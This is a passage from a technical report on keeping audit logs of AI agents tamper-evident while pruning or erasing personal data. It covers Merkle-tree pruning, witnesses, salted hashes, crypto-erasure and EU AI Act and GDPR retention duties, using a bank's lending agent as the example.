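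A better solution is to copy e₃ out of the log together with its inclusion proof, the hashes d and p, and then prune the log as planned. If the court computes K from e₃, d and p and gets the value the bank kept, the copy is genuine. With a hash chain, the copy would have to include every entry from e₃ up to the next hash that the bank keeps, and those entries may concern other customers.

### Checkpoints older than the cut

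Pruning can leave people who hold old checkpoints unable to link them to the current log. Suppose the applicant's lawyer received a checkpoint when the log had three entries. Its root is the hash of p and c, where c is the hash of e₃. To link this root to the current one, the lawyer needs a consistency proof made of c, d, p and m. The bank can still compute m, but it has deleted c, d and p. It can't recover them from K, because a hash can't be reversed to find the values that went into it.

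The lawyer then can't tell an honest log from one in which the bank rewrote e₂, computed a new K and deleted the evidence. Her old checkpoint is still genuine, but she has nothing to compare it with.

If she or the bank saved c, d and p before the deletion, she can still show that her checkpoint is consistent with the current tree. She hashes p and c and gets the root in her checkpoint. She then hashes c and d to get q, and p and q to get K, which is part of the current tree. A checkpoint for exactly four entries needs no saved proof, since its root is K. Benjamin and colleagues require operators to provide consistency proofs only between checkpoints that extend past the cut, so holders of older checkpoints have to save the proofs they need.

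Before each pruning, the operator of an audit log should also compute and publish a proof from every checkpoint it has given out to one at or after the cut, because no one can produce these proofs afterward. If the 30,000 agents' log has one checkpoint a day, the proofs for 180 days take up at most 213 KB. If they all lead to the same checkpoint, the operator needs only one more proof at the next pruning to carry them all forward.

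A second option is to delete the entries and keep the hash of each one. All the old proofs would still work. For the 71 billion records, the hashes take up 2.3 TB a year, about a sixteenth of the space the records occupy. However, someone may be able to guess the content of a short entry and confirm the guess with its hash.

The bank should keep dated checkpoints, with the witnesses' signatures, well beyond the life of the entries. A checkpoint from October shows that e₂ was in the log by October. The applicant may suspect that the bank wrote e₂ after she complained, and only a checkpoint from before the complaint can rule that out. Benjamin and colleagues see no need to keep the signatures on old checkpoints, since each new checkpoint covers everything in the previous ones. That is reasonable for certificates, but an audit log also needs its old checkpoints as proof of when entries existed.

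### Checking the boundary

After an operator prunes a log, nobody can fully check the part before the cutoff. An auditor can still read any later entry and verify its place in the log, but for earlier entries she depends on what other people saved. If the log has a 180-day window, a new auditor appointed in October starts with no entries from before April, even if an earlier auditor examined every one.

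The operator should record each deletion in the log itself. A new entry can state that the bank deleted entries 1 to 1,000,000 on 1 July under its 180-day rule, and list who approved the deletion and which hashes the bank kept. The bank then can't remove the record of the deletion unnoticed.

Such an announcement doesn't prove that the deleted entries were old enough. Benjamin and colleagues concede that confirming this may be impossible without another copy of the log or a list of expiry dates from someone trustworthy. If all entries have the same retention period, dated checkpoints from a witness are enough to confirm it. On 1 July, the auditor looks up the witness's checkpoint from 2 January, 180 days earlier. If the log had at least 1,000,000 entries by then, every deleted entry was old enough. If it had only 900,000, the bank deleted 100,000 entries too early. The auditor can do this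 check without seeing the deleted content.

A dishonest bank could also commit to hashes whose entries it never intends to show anyone. A witness that checks only consistency proofs wouldn't notice, because it never sees the entries. After 180 days, the bank could say that the entries had expired. To prevent this, an auditor can request random entries before the 180 days are up. If the bank is hiding 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one hidden entry.

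Early deletion does less damage in a certificate log than in an audit log. Browsers reject expired certificates anyway, and if an issuer hides an entry that is still valid, browser makers can block the certificate by its known number. A bank's loan refusal can't be undone this way. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of keeping certificate entries for six months after expiry, so that people who monitor the log have time to look for certificates that should not exist. That period may be too short for an audit log, because people harmed by a decision may take longer to notice.

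### Witnesses and outside anchors

The protection against truncation, rewriting and early deletion all depends on checkpoints outside the bank's control. The bank can place them there in several ways, which differ in cost and in whom the auditor has to trust:

| Method | What the outsider does | Cost | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | A customer or auditor stores the bank's signed root | Negligible | The recipient keeps it, and the signing key is safe |
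| Time-stamping authority | Signs the root together with the date | Low | The authority doesn't issue false dates |
| Transparency log | Adds the root to a public log | Low | The operator of that log, or its own witnesses |
| Witness | Checks that each checkpoint extends the last one, then countersigns | Low | Enough witnesses are honest |
| Mirror | Checks the log and stores a full copy | Much higher | Enough mirrors are honest, and they protect the data |
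| Public blockchain | Stores the root permanently | Depends on fees and frequency | The blockchain remains available and nobody can rewrite it |

A witness is cheap to run because it stores only the latest size and root of each log. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a witness doesn't guarantee that the entries still exist. A mirror does, at least for as long as its operator agrees to keep them. They favour mirrors where running full public logs is already affordable. Certificates are public, but a mirror of the bank's log would hold every applicant's income and debts, and the bank would have to make sure that expired entries are deleted from the mirror too. It makes more sense for the bank to use a witness for the log and keep a private, encrypted backup of the entries.

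A blockchain can serve parties who share no trusted witness, but it may be expensive. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates, from 100 test transactions and assumed fees, that publishing each root on Ethereum's main network would cost about $6.90. Publishing one every hour would cost around $60,000 a year, and one every minute $3.6 million, compared with about $1,200 on a low-fee network. These figures are rough because fees fluctuate. A business with a regular auditor can get similar protection from a witness at much lower cost.

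A time-stamping authority or blockchain accepts any root it receives without checking whether it extends the previous one, so somebody has to compare them later. Pruning can make that comparison impossible. A root from January stays on the blockchain permanently, but without a saved consistency proof, nobody can verify that the current log extends it.

Witnesses make this comparison, so the operator has to plan its pruning around them. If a witness has been offline since January and the bank prunes past the last checkpoint the witness accepted, the bank can't provide the proof the witness needs to continue. The bank should wait for every active witness to accept a checkpoint beyond the planned cut, or save the necessary proofs.

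The number of required signatures determines how hard it is to maintain two versions of a log. Suppose auditors accept a checkpoint signed by k of n witnesses. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the bank needs at least 2k − n witnesses to sign both. If one signature out of three is enough, it needs no dishonest witnesses, because it can show each version to a different honest one. If two out of three are required, it needs one dishonest witness, and with four out of five it needs three. Stricter rules also make outages more of a problem. If four out of five witnesses must sign, the log can't get an acceptable checkpoint while two are offline.

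If one signature is enough, auditors can still expose the fraud by comparing all the witnesses' checkpoints, as Benjamin and colleagues recommend. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test in which researchers created a second version of the log at ten different points. Each version passed every check on its own, but comparison with the published roots exposed all ten forks.

Witnesses also have to be independent of the operator. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (Chopra and Rathi, 2026) adapts the certificate proposal to the internal systems of phone networks. In its design, the certificate issuer, the parties that countersign its log and the systems that rely on it all belong to one organisation. The design can catch faults and an intruder who controls only part of the system, but the organisation could still rewrite the whole log.

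### What survives a deletion

If the bank prunes its log properly and witnesses hold its checkpoints, several things remain verifiable:

- **Order:** An inclusion proof also shows an entry's position, so the auditor knows that e₆ came after e₅ and that four deleted entries came before both.
- **Count:** Checkpoints show how many entries the log had at each date. This is a count of positions, and some may be empty. Benjamin and colleagues explicitly allow entries without content.
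- **Integrity of the rest:** A change to any remaining entry changes the root.
- **Copies held elsewhere:** If the applicant saved e₂ and its proof, she can show that her copy is genuine.

The deleted content can't be recovered from K. K would look equally random whether the agent had queried the applicant's debts or a stranger's, so it can't help the bank defend itself or the applicant accuse the bank. A saved copy of the content is also of limited use without a saved proof, because the applicant can hash the copy but no longer has the neighbouring hashes that would connect it to K.

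*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) aims for audit records that set reliable limits on an agent's behaviour even when some of the evidence is missing. Hashes alone can't do this, but the bank could add totals to each closing entry, such as the number of credit queries and how many of them matched an open application. An outside auditor would have to check and sign these totals before the entries are deleted, since nobody can recount them afterward.

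### Two readings of "append-only"

Whether a pruned log is still append-only depends on how the term is defined. In the strict sense, any deletion breaks the guarantee. Zhang takes this view. One stated goal of the design is that nobody can modify or delete a recorded event, and the entries are numbered consecutively. The guarantee is easy to check because a missing number is always a violation, whether or not the entry had expired. But a bank that makes this guarantee would break it by deleting a customer's data from the log.

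"Append-only" can also mean that the operator can't change, reorder or secretly remove recorded entries, but may delete old ones under a rule it announced beforehand. Benjamin and colleagues use the term this way, calling their logs append-only while allowing operators to prune them.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) shows why the two readings can differ. Cox worries that an operator might add a record today and remove it tomorrow. His log must therefore be able to prove that it contains any of its records and that it extends any earlier version a client remembers. A pruned log can't provide these proofs for the deleted part unless someone saved them. But a scheduled deletion that everyone knew about doesn't seem to be the kind of deception Cox was worried about.

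The second reading is more useful for logs that contain personal data, but easier to abuse. An operator that can set the retention rule after an incident, or delete entries without recording it, can pass off a cover-up as routine expiry. The bank should publish the rule before the entries exist, and outsiders should be able to check the boundary against dated checkpoints.

A bank can also apply each reading to a different part of its records. It can treat the closing entries, deletion notices, kept hashes and witnessed checkpoints as strictly append-only and never delete them. These are small and don't need to contain customer data. The transcripts and tool results can expire under the published rule. This works for deletion by age, but if an applicant asks the bank to erase her data, the bank can't prune her entries without also deleting everything before them.

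## Can the content of single entries be erased while the log stays verifiable?

Suppose a customer withdraws his loan application and asks the bank to erase his data, which no law requires it to keep. The data is in 40 entries in the middle of a log of 100,000, with other customers' entries in between. The bank can erase the content of these 40 entries and keep the rest of the log verifiable, but only if it prepared for this when it wrote the 40 entries.

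A simple hash chain doesn't stay fully verifiable when single entries are erased. If the bank deletes e₂, nobody can compute h₂ from h₁. The stored h₂ can still be used with e₃ to check h₃, but it can no longer be used to check e₁, so an employee could rewrite e₁ and store a matching h₁ without being detected. Forty deletions can split the chain into 41 pieces, with only the last still linked to the newest checkpoint.

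In a Merkle tree, the bank can delete the 40 entries and keep only their hashes, which take up 1,280 bytes. A hash chain also allows this if it covers a digest of each entry (dᵢ = H(eᵢ), then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)). But someone may be able to work out the deleted content from the remaining digests.

### Salted hashes

Suppose an entry consists of a standard phrase for a credit query and an eight-digit customer number. There are only 100 million possible numbers, so a program that computes ten million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds and find the one that produces the stored digest. Anyone who knows the format can therefore recover the erased entry.

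A salt prevents this. It is a random number, say of 128 bits, that goes into the hash together with the content:

1. For each entry, the software draws a new salt and stores it with the content in an ordinary database outside the log.
2. It computes d = H(salt ‖ content) and writes d into the log, along with whatever should stay permanently, such as the kind of action.
3. An auditor who wants to check the entry gets the salt and the content from the database, hashes them and compares the result with d.
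4. To erase the entry, the bank deletes the salt and the content from the database and appends a new entry recording the erasure.

Afterwards, a checker can recompute the whole chain and see that the bank erased the content of 40 entries. She can't recover the content by guessing, because trying every salt would take about 10¹⁹ years, even at a trillion attempts a second. If the customer saved a copy of an entry with its salt, he can still prove that the copy is genuine.

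The salt has to be deleted along with the content, whereas password databases normally keep each salt next to its hash. Every entry also needs its own salt, because with a shared one, identical contents would have identical digests, and the bank couldn't delete the salt for one customer without losing it for the others. The software can hash each field separately, so that the bank can erase the record of a customer's debts and keep the amount he asked for.

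Racioppi (2026) proposes something similar for single values in *Mandato*. Mandato is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a signed authorisation. Its log replaces sensitive arguments with hash commitments (digests that the operator can later match to the original values), so that the log doesn't accumulate people's data. Racioppi doesn't specify a salt, and without one, customer numbers would be easy to guess from their digests.

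The log also records how each rule in the authorisation applied to the call. If an agent may query only customer 48213907, and the log shows that the call passed this rule, a reader who has the authorisation can work out the number even if it is hashed. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

### Destroying the key

Crypto-erasure destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the data in place. The bank creates a random key for each customer and stores the keys outside the log. The logging program encrypts each entry's content with the customer's key, writes the encrypted text into the log and includes that text in the hash. When the bank deletes the key, all of that customer's 40 entries become unreadable at once. The log doesn't change, so every hash still matches.

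This also works for copies that the bank can't edit, such as those on write-once storage or old backup tapes, provided that the key isn't on the same tapes.

With one key per customer, a million keys take 32 MB, but the bank can only erase all of a customer's entries or none. If six of the 40 entries are under a legal hold, it has to save readable copies of those six elsewhere before deleting the key. One key per record avoids this, but the 71 billion records a year in the storage estimate would need 2.3 TB of keys. The bank could compute all these keys from one master key, but it could then recreate any key it had deleted.

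A tree of keys solves the storage problem. Each key generates the two below it, and the keys at the bottom encrypt the records. To erase one record, the bank discards every key on the path from the top down to that record and keeps the keys that branch directly off that path. For 71 billion records, that leaves at most 37 keys, from which the bank can generate every record's key except the erased record's.

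Some entries concern two people. In the January case, the agent read a stranger's debts while processing the applicant's loan. If the software encrypted the whole entry under the applicant's key, the bank couldn't erase the stranger's debts without destroying the applicant's evidence. Encrypting each field under the key of the person it concerns would help in principle, but the software attributed the debts to the applicant, so it would have encrypted them under her key.

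With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a dishonest operator can also prepare one encrypted text that decrypts to two different readable texts under two different keys. If the log hashes only the encrypted text, the operator can later present whichever version it prefers. Adding a hash of the key to the entry prevents this.

The bank can't prove to outsiders that it has destroyed a key, because it might have made a copy. It could keep its keys in a hardware security module, a device that is designed not to release keys and can sign a statement that it deleted one. The customer would still have to trust the device's maker, and the bank's word that the key never existed elsewhere. The bank could also split the key with an outside trustee, so that the data becomes unreadable when either deletes its half. But the trustee would have to take part whenever the bank reads an entry,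 and the bank could secretly keep the full key from an earlier reading.

Geambasu and colleagues built Vanish to avoid trusting any single party. It scattered pieces of each key across a public file-sharing network, whose computers discard old data after some hours. In 2010 other researchers showed that an attacker could cheaply join the network under many identities and copy the pieces before they expired.

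### A worked design: aiAuthZ

The audit log in *aiAuthZ* combines encryption with digests and stores each decision about a tool call as a row in a hash chain. When a row is older than the retention period, the software clears its encrypted content, marks it as redacted and appends a new row that records the redaction. It never deletes a row. According to the paper, the design also works for individual erasure requests.

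| Part of the row | After erasure |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and previous row's hash | Unchanged |
| Decision and the reason for it | Unchanged |
| Digest of the content | Unchanged |
| Encrypted content | Empty |
| Redaction stamp | Added |

The row's hash covers the decision and the digest but not the encrypted content, so the chain still verifies from the first row. A checker would see that the gateway made 40 decisions, what each one was and that the bank later erased the details.

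The software adds the redaction stamp to a row later without breaking the chain, so the stamp can't be part of the row's hash. An administrator could therefore clear and stamp a row without recording the redaction, and the checker would miss it unless it compared the stamped rows with the redactions recorded in the chain.

The software deletes the encrypted text and keeps the key, although *aiAuthZ* calls this crypto-erasure. One master key protects all sensitive data, so destroying it would make every customer's content unreadable. Anyone with that key and an old backup can still read the 40 entries, so the paper's description of erased content as unrecoverable is true of the live database at most. If each customer had a separate key, the bank could extend the erasure to its backups by destroying that customer's key.

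The digests are another weakness. The paper describes an unsalted SHA-256 hash of each message, so a short message such as "Yes, approve it" would be easy to guess from its digest. The gateway also issues a receipt for each accepted message, a QR code that contains the digest and is designed to survive forwarding and screenshots. Deleting the content doesn't remove these digests from other people's mailboxes.

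The reason recorded for a decision can also contain personal data. In one example in the paper, the reason includes the path of a file the agent was not allowed to open. If the file had been named after the customer, the customer's name would remain in the chain after the erasure.

### Proving that a deletion followed a rule

An employee could invent an erasure request to delete an embarrassing entry. The log would show the erasure but not whether the bank was entitled to make it. Crosby and Wallach designed their 2009 tree to support what they call safe deletion, in which an operator can prove that it deleted only what a rule allowed.

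Each node in the tree has a summary of the entries below it as well as a hash, and the hash of the node above covers both. For example, the summary could be the last year in which the bank must keep the entries. Each parent takes the later of its two children's years:

```
               2051
             /      \
         2032        2051
         /  \        /  \
      2032  2032  2051  2032
       #1    #2    #3    #4
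```

In 2033 the bank can delete entries 1 and 2 and keep only the node above them. If a checker asks for entry 1, the bank shows her that node and its connection to the root. Because a parent's year is never earlier than a child's, the node's year, 2032, proves that neither entry had to be kept longer. The bank can also delete entry 4, keeping its hash and year. It can't delete entry 3, because every node above it has the year 2051.

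Crosby and Wallach tested this on four million events from a university's servers by deleting everything except the events from one machine. Building the reduced tree took 14 seconds. The deletion removed 98.08% of the events but only 95.1% of the tree's nodes, because each deleted stretch leaves a node behind. The overhead grows when the surviving entries are far apart. As with pruning, auditors have to check any checkpoint inside a stretch before it is deleted.

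The kind of summary is fixed when the log starts. This suits retention dates, which the bank knows when it writes an entry, but not erasure requests, which come later. The bank could use customer numbers as the summary, and a checker could then confirm that all 40 deleted entries belonged to the customer who asked, but his number would remain in the log in 40 places. A random label for each customer would be better, if the bank stores the list linking labels to names separately from the log and deletes his line from it. The proof also relies on whoever submits an event to label it correctly.

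### Entries that expire at different times

Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, gives an example of a chain whose entries have very different retention periods. KYA (Know Your Agents) is open-source software for scoring and auditing agents that keeps a separate chain for each run. In the example, one loan application produces 20 to 30 entries. The fourth records the result of an identity check, which the bank must keep for six years. The fifth records the result of a sanctions check, which the example treats as classified and requires to be kept for at least 25 years. These periods are best read as illustrations, since Quadri's appendix gives five years for the identity-check rule, and the US sanctions list is public.

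The bank can delete the identity check after six years, but it must keep the head of the chain (its latest hash) for 25 years because of the sanctions entry. The head alone isn't enough to verify that entry, because each hash in KYA covers a full entry. If the run ends with entry 10, connecting entry 5 to the final hash requires the full text of entries 6 to 10, which may have expired long ago. If the hashes covered digests instead, five 32-byte digests would be enough. A tree with retention dates would also solve the problem.

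KYA's checking program treats a missing beginning as normal expiry, which it calls a "clean cut", rather than as tampering. It doesn't seem to do the same for gaps in the middle. If entries 5 and 9 had to be kept for 25 years and the ones between them expired, the program would apparently report a broken chain.

KYA also uses keyed hashes, like Bernstein's program, so the bank has to keep the chain's secret key safe for the full 25 years.

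### Chameleon hashes

A redactable log lets an authorised person replace an entry's content without changing its hash. It uses a chameleon hash, for which only the holder of a secret key can find different content with the same hash.

One version calculates the hash of a content m and a random number r as gᵐ · yʳ, where y = gˣ and x is the secret key. For a small example, let g = 2 and x = 3, so y = 8, and divide every result by 23 and keep the remainder. An entry with m = 5 and r = 4 has the hash 18. To replace the content with m = 7, the key holder chooses r = 7 and gets 18 again. The hashes match because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, and 5 + 3 · 4 = 17 and 7 + 3 · 7 = 28 leave the same remainder when divided by 11. In practice the numbers have hundreds of digits, and nobody could work out which r to use without knowing x.

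For the erasure request, the bank would replace the contents of 40 entries with the word "erased". No hash in the chain changes, so even a checkpoint that a witness signed in March still matches. However, the bank could replace a refusal with an approval in the same way, and the checker would not detect it. Everyone has to trust the key holder, which defeats the purpose of a log meant to expose a dishonest operator. The bank, its auditor and a regulator could each hold part of the key and record every replacement in an ordinary chain, but all three would then have to cooperate on every request.

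In this simple version, a single replacement also reveals the key. Anyone who has both the old pair (5, 4) and the new pair (7, 7) can solve for x and then rewrite the log at will. Later versions avoid this problem.

Chameleon hashes have a privacy advantage. Once the bank has deleted the old content and its random number, the remaining hash fits every possible content equally well, so no amount of computing can recover the original. But a salted hash is practically as safe and gives nobody the power to rewrite entries, so it is the better choice for an audit log that only needs to blank them.

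### Copies and traces

The customer's data is probably in more than the 40 entries the search found. Because every model call repeats the earlier context, his income may appear in each later call of the same run. It may also be in a summary the agent wrote, notes it saved for other sessions, a search index and the model provider's copy. If the bank erases the original but misses the summary, it loses the better evidence and still holds the personal data.

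Restoring a backup can undo an erasure. If the bank's database fails in July and staff restore the copy from May, the customer's erased salts and contents return with it. The bank then has to repeat every deletion recorded in the log's erasure entries since May, so it should store a copy of these entries separately from the database.

The data left in the log may still identify the customer. Suppose a row still shows a credit query at 14:02:07 on 3 March after its content is erased. The credit bureau's list has one query from the bank at that second, listed with his customer number. An auditor uses the same match to reconcile the two logs, so the bank can't remove this risk without making reconciliation harder. The bank could put the exact time in the erasable part of the entry and permanently keep only the date and the order.

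The record of the erasure can also reveal information. If an entry lists 40 row numbers under one request, every reader can see that these rows concern the same person. The bank can avoid this by processing several requests together.

### Do hashes count as personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has issued guidelines on blockchains. *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025), a summary of the April 2025 version by the consultancy 2B Advice, reports that hashed and encrypted data can still be personal data and fall fully under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The board nevertheless recommended keeping personal data off the blockchain and storing only hashes or commitments on it.

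The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) is dated 7 July 2026. Judging by the headline of PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board still wants personal data kept off the chain. The board has also opened a consultation on draft guidelines about anonymisation, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), so it may further refine its treatment of hashes.

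FullyCrypto's *European Data Protection Board Issues Blockchain GDPR Guidelines* quotes the board as saying that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". A blockchain's participants can at least point out that strangers hold the copies. A bank is in a weaker position with its internal log, because it chose the design and controls the storage.

Whether a hash is personal data depends largely on who holds it and what else they have. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind it. A witness that holds only the log's root probably has no such means, but a bank that still has the salts does. Once the bank has deleted an entry's salt and content, it can argue that the digest no longer relates to anyone, as long as the rest of the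 row doesn't identify the customer.

The argument is harder to make for crypto-erasure, because the complete data still exists in encrypted form. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote in 2018 that destroying the key comes close to the effect of erasure, but did not call the two equivalent. The bank should therefore delete the encrypted text wherever it can, and rely on destroying the key for the copies it can't reach.

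### How proofs age

A record kept for 25 years may outlast the cryptography that protects it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach built their prototype with SHA-1 hashes and 1024-bit DSA signatures, both common at the time. The US standards body NIST stopped approving new signatures of that strength after 2013, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A log that used these methods from 2009 to 2034 would rely on outdated cryptography for most of that period.

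An attacker who can work out a signing key can produce checkpoints with false dates. The 2017 attack on SHA-1 is more limited, because the attacker has to prepare both colliding files in advance and can't use it to replace an honest entry from 2010. So an old entry can remain credible after its hash function has weakened, if the bank can show that it existed before the attack was possible.

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to preserve this proof by renewing time stamps:

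1. A time-stamping authority signs the log's root together with the date.
2. Before the authority's signature becomes unsafe or its certificate expires, the bank obtains a new time stamp that covers the old one. This doesn't require the log's contents.
3. Before the hash function becomes unsafe, the bank hashes all the entries again with a stronger one, includes the earlier time stamps and gets a new time stamp on the result.

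A checker in 2051 starts with the newest time stamp, whose methods are still sound. That time stamp proves that the previous one existed before its methods became unsound, and so on back to 2026. The bank can't make up for a missed renewal later, because by then anyone might have forged the older time stamp.

Racioppi plans to put standard time stamps on Mandato's checkpoints, and later "qualified" ones, which EU law presumes to be accurate. The signatures can also include the certificate data that a future checker needs. The operator would still have to renew all of this for records that must last for decades.

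Erased entries complicate the third step. The bank no longer has the content of the customer's 40 entries, so it can only hash their old digests again. This preserves the entries' place in the log. But if someone learns to construct false content that matches an old digest, the customer's saved copy will no longer prove anything unless he had it time-stamped again before then.

Entries whose key the bank has destroyed don't have this problem, because their encrypted text can still be hashed, but they could become readable later. Experts expect AES-256, a standard encryption method, to withstand even quantum computers. But if the bank ever sent the customer's key to another system under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, someone who recorded that message could recover the key with a large quantum computer and read the 40 entries from any surviving copy.

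## What do laws and standards require to be kept, and for how long?

The AI Act requires a bank in the European Union to keep some of its logs for at least six months, but the GDPR forbids keeping data about identifiable people for longer than necessary. A court can also order the bank to stop deleting logs, and many industries have their own retention periods.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The Act imposes logging duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the loan agent is covered but a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens is not.

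The central rule, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must log events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the supplier monitor it after sale, and help the user monitor it in operation. These purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They don't have to record faces that matched nobody, so an auditor couldn't use a log with only the required fields to find the people the system missed.

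The Act divides the duty to keep logs between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses it. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both. Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers in nearly the same words. The much longer period for documentation comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*:

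| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

An authority that investigates the loan agent after five years can therefore expect to learn how its developers designed it, but perhaps not what it did to any particular applicant. One justification for the difference is that design documents contain little personal data and don't grow with every loan.

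Six months is the minimum. That would hardly be "appropriate to the intended purpose" for a bank whose customers often complain after a year, but the Act gives no method for working out a longer period.

The duty covers logs "under their control", so it depends on where the logs are. The bank controls them if it installs the lending agent on its own machines, but if it rents an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may control most of them. The company that supplies only the language model may be neither provider nor deployer of the lending system, in which case neither article requires it to keep its copies of the calls. According to EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A provider could use that agreement to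 obtain the model supplier's records.

Under a special rule, financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by EU financial services law. This could mean that they must keep the logs for as long as they keep that documentation, often several years, or only that they must file the two together. The bank in the loan example would be unwise to rely on the second reading and delete its logs after six months.

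### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 doesn't specify a file format or require logs to include the full input of every model call. It also doesn't explicitly require tamper evidence, so a text file that any administrator can edit might satisfy its wording. The Act's cybersecurity rules require protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, but they do little to stop an operator from altering its own log.

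Courts regularly accept ordinary business records and decide how much weight to give them. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* therefore goes too far when it argues that logs have no value as evidence if a company can silently alter them and can't show that it didn't. Its author is building a tool that signs agents' logs. Still, a bank that can produce a witnessed checkpoint from January can much more easily show that the entries it covers haven't been changed since.

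A company that fails to keep the required logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Most of the mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often couldn't prove that the policies covered the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. The sample is small and comes from paid work, though Wityak described similar problems.

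### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Many guides still state that these duties began on 2 August 2026. That was the original date, and both Sharma's article and the one in Help Net Security give it because they appeared before the law changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

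| Kind of high-risk system | Logging and retention duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. They left the six-month rule for deployers unchanged. The AI Act didn't require the bank to keep any log for a loan refused in January 2026.

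Some systems will stay exempt after these dates. If the bank puts its agent into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the agent's design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A bank that replaces the underlying language model every few months may struggle to argue that the design is still the same, but the Act doesn't settle the question. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

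The Omnibus exempted machines such as industrial robots from the Act's main requirements. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, the power to order a company to retain all data and documents needed to check its compliance, like a legal hold. This power covers the systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, or after a continuing one ends. A company that keeps logs for six months has only the most recent tenth of the logs from that period, and an order to retain data can't recover logs it has already deleted.

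### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards should eventually turn Article 12 into more specific requirements. When the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Neither of the two standards on AI logging was final at last report.

The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard that covers the general capabilities a logging system needs and a model for the information in it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. Its European edition is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

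The second, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft that builds on the first and connects it to the Act. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. If that date holds, companies will have about six months to apply the standard before the Annex III duties begin. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft distinguishes changes within a system, such as changes to its data or performance, from changes to its users or environment.

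The draft ties retention to the kind of harm a system could cause. If an identified hazard could lead to irreversible harm, the logs must cover the period until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is close to the condition D ≤ W, where D is the detection delay and W is the retention window. For an agent that gives pension advice, it could mean keeping logs for decades. To apply the rule, the provider must estimate how long such harm takes to discover, and companies that have closed late complaints as unanswerable will have poor data for the estimate.

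The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition and still be useless to the applicant, because an agent that queries the wrong person's debts may be the correct version operating within its intended purpose.

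The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. The bank's software could therefore write an entry when an approval doesn't arrive, so an auditor wouldn't have to guess whether nobody gave the approval or the log lost it. Comments from national standards bodies may still change any of these provisions.

### When a minimum and a maximum both apply

Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, but sets no fixed period. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions apply to data that EU or national law requires the organisation to keep and to data it needs for legal claims.

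The bank's retention window W must therefore satisfy m ≤ W ≤ M. The AI Act sets the minimum, m, at six months or more. The maximum, M, is the time when the bank no longer has a good reason to keep the data, so it differs between entries.

Suppose the duties already apply and the applicant asks the bank in March to erase her January entries. The bank must refuse to erase any entry that the AI Act requires it to keep. If she asks again in August, the six months have passed, and the bank needs another reason to keep them, such as a pending dispute or a duty under lending law. Without one, it must erase the entries or remove everything that identifies her. It can use the salts and keys described earlier to keep the rest of its log verifiable.

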